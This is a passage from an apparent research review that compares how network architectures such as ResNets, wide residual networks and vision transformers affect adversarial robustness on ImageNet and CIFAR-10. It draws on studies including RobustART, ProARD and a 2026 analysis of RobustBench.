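*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 well-known architectures on ImageNet, from ResNets to vision transformers. The researchers kept the training settings as similar as possible, with 100 epochs and the same data augmentation for all, but used a different optimiser for transformers. The comparison used normal training, and they trained only a few of the architectures adversarially.

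Architecture made a large difference to robustness at similar size. WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy under PGD at 0.5/255 was 36.6% and 23.7%. RepVGG folds its skip connections into its convolutions after training, but the two networks also differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one component.

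The budget of 0.5/255 is an eighth of the usual one for ImageNet. At larger budgets, normally trained networks keep too little accuracy to compare. The accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 under the worst of several attacks fell from 22.3% at the smallest budgets to 0.06% at the middle ones (2/255 for $\ell_\infty$). The ranking of networks also changed with the budget. Under PGD, DeiT transformers were more accurate than ResNeXts at 0.5/255 but less accurate at 2/255.

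Tang and colleagues concluded that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks of similar size. In the 2025 fine-tuning study, which used adversarial training, convolutional networks did better overall.

To study individual parts more closely, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,200 smaller networks from three large ones, two based on ResNet and one on MobileNetV3. Each small network uses a subset of the large network's weights, so it does not need separate training. They used half of the sample to test overall size and the other half to test input size, kernel size, depth and the expansion ratio inside the block, with 50 networks per factor from each large network.

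Shared weights add another source of error, because a small network's score depends on how the large one was trained. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained shared-weight networks to be robust and changed how they selected the small networks during training. Their method raised accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% compared with random selection. Differences between small networks may therefore partly reflect how well each was trained.

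### Where the robust families stand in 2026

By July 2026, networks from the component studies no longer led RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024. The leader for CIFAR-10 is a WRN-94-16 with 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy, 4.21 points above the best Ra network. The leader for ImageNet is Swin-L, a transformer, with 62.12%, 13.18 points above RobArch-L. However, Swin-T, a smaller model from the same family, did much worse than ResNet-50 in the Fast-AT comparison.

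Both leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a network's features sparser after training. Neither owes its basic design to the component studies.

WRN-94-16 is an ordinary wide residual network made deeper. Based on the depth and width in its name, it has about 366 million parameters, over a third more than WRN-70-16. More data probably explains much of its high score, since an unmodified WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images. The remaining 4.59 points could come from size, longer training, still more data or MeanSparse, but Bunzel doesn't separate their effects.

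The training recipe could account for much of the gap on ImageNet, since Singh and colleagues' recipe added 11.5 points to ConvNeXt-T. Swin-L also has about 197 million parameters in its usual form, almost twice as many as RobArch-L. Bunzel lists 29 of the 30 ImageNet models as using no additional training data, but gives no details of their pre-training.

The lead also doesn't show that transformers are better than convolutional networks. The ConvNeXt-L in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reached 60.1% on 1,000 images, too few to distinguish its score from Swin-L's.

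Bunzel mainly studies how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. He subtracts the clean accuracy of a normally trained network with the same or a similar architecture from that of the robust network. The average difference was −7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and −8.52 on ImageNet. The leading networks reach 93.6% and 78.80% clean accuracy, respectively.

These figures provide little evidence on whether adversarial training reduces performance less in the component-derived families. For modified designs such as the Ra wide residual networks, Bunzel uses the closest standard architecture as the reference, so the difference combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of the redesign. Measuring the effect of adversarial training directly would require a normally trained version of the same Ra network.

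The loss of clean accuracy may also depend on the architecture, but Tang and colleagues provide only weak evidence for this. In their experiments, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% and ViT-B/16's from 66.6% to 60.1%. The transformer's accuracy had less room to fall because it was already low, as the shared training settings suited it badly. With a recipe designed for transformers, it reached 75.1% before any adversarial training.

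### Agreement and conflict with the component studies

The equal-size comparison by Jung and colleagues is consistent with the preference for depth on ImageNet. Placing two convolutions in a row makes a network deeper without adding parameters. Peng and colleagues also found that networks became more robust when made deeper and narrower at a fixed size.

The evidence on the last stage appears to conflict. Tang and colleagues found that a deeper last stage was associated with greater robustness in all three of their large networks, whereas Peng's and Huang's teams recommend a small one. This may be because Tang and colleagues let the network grow as the last stage became deeper, while Peng and colleagues kept the total size constant, so a smaller last stage left room for more blocks earlier on. An extra block in the last stage could therefore improve robustness a little, even if the same parameters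 would improve it more elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues also found that networks with a larger total kernel size were more robust, but saw no pattern for kernel size in any single stage. This agrees in direction with the ResNet-50 result. It doesn't show that the kernels themselves are responsible, because larger kernels can add parameters here too.

Input size gives clearer agreement. Larger images went with lower robustness in all three large networks, and Huang and colleagues saw the same when they enlarged small images. A simple calculation may explain it. If every one of $n$ pixel values can change by $\varepsilon$, the total perturbation measured in the $\ell_2$ norm can reach

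$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Increasing the image size from 224×224 (EfficientNet-B0) to 260×260 (EfficientNet-B2) raises this limit by 16%. Tang and colleagues found that larger EfficientNets were less robust under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but more robust under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, where the limit on the total perturbation doesn't grow with image size.

The collections provide almost no evidence about two of the main components, squeeze-and-excitation (SE) modules and the stem. The cells in NAS-Bench-201 contain no SE modules, and all its networks have the same stem. RobustART includes networks with SE and with different stems, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of either component.

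The evidence conflicts most clearly on how a better architecture improves robustness. In the cell collection, the best designs at every level of sparsity kept about 60% of their clean accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so the stronger cells were more robust mainly because they had higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the share kept at 4/255 rose from 54.6% in ResNet-50 to 63.9% in Ra ResNet-50. The largest increases, calculated from the intermediate steps, came with the new depths and widths (3.9 points) and with SiLU (3.4 points). NAS-Bench-201 fixes the number of cells per stage, the channel counts and the activation, so it leaves out these changes.
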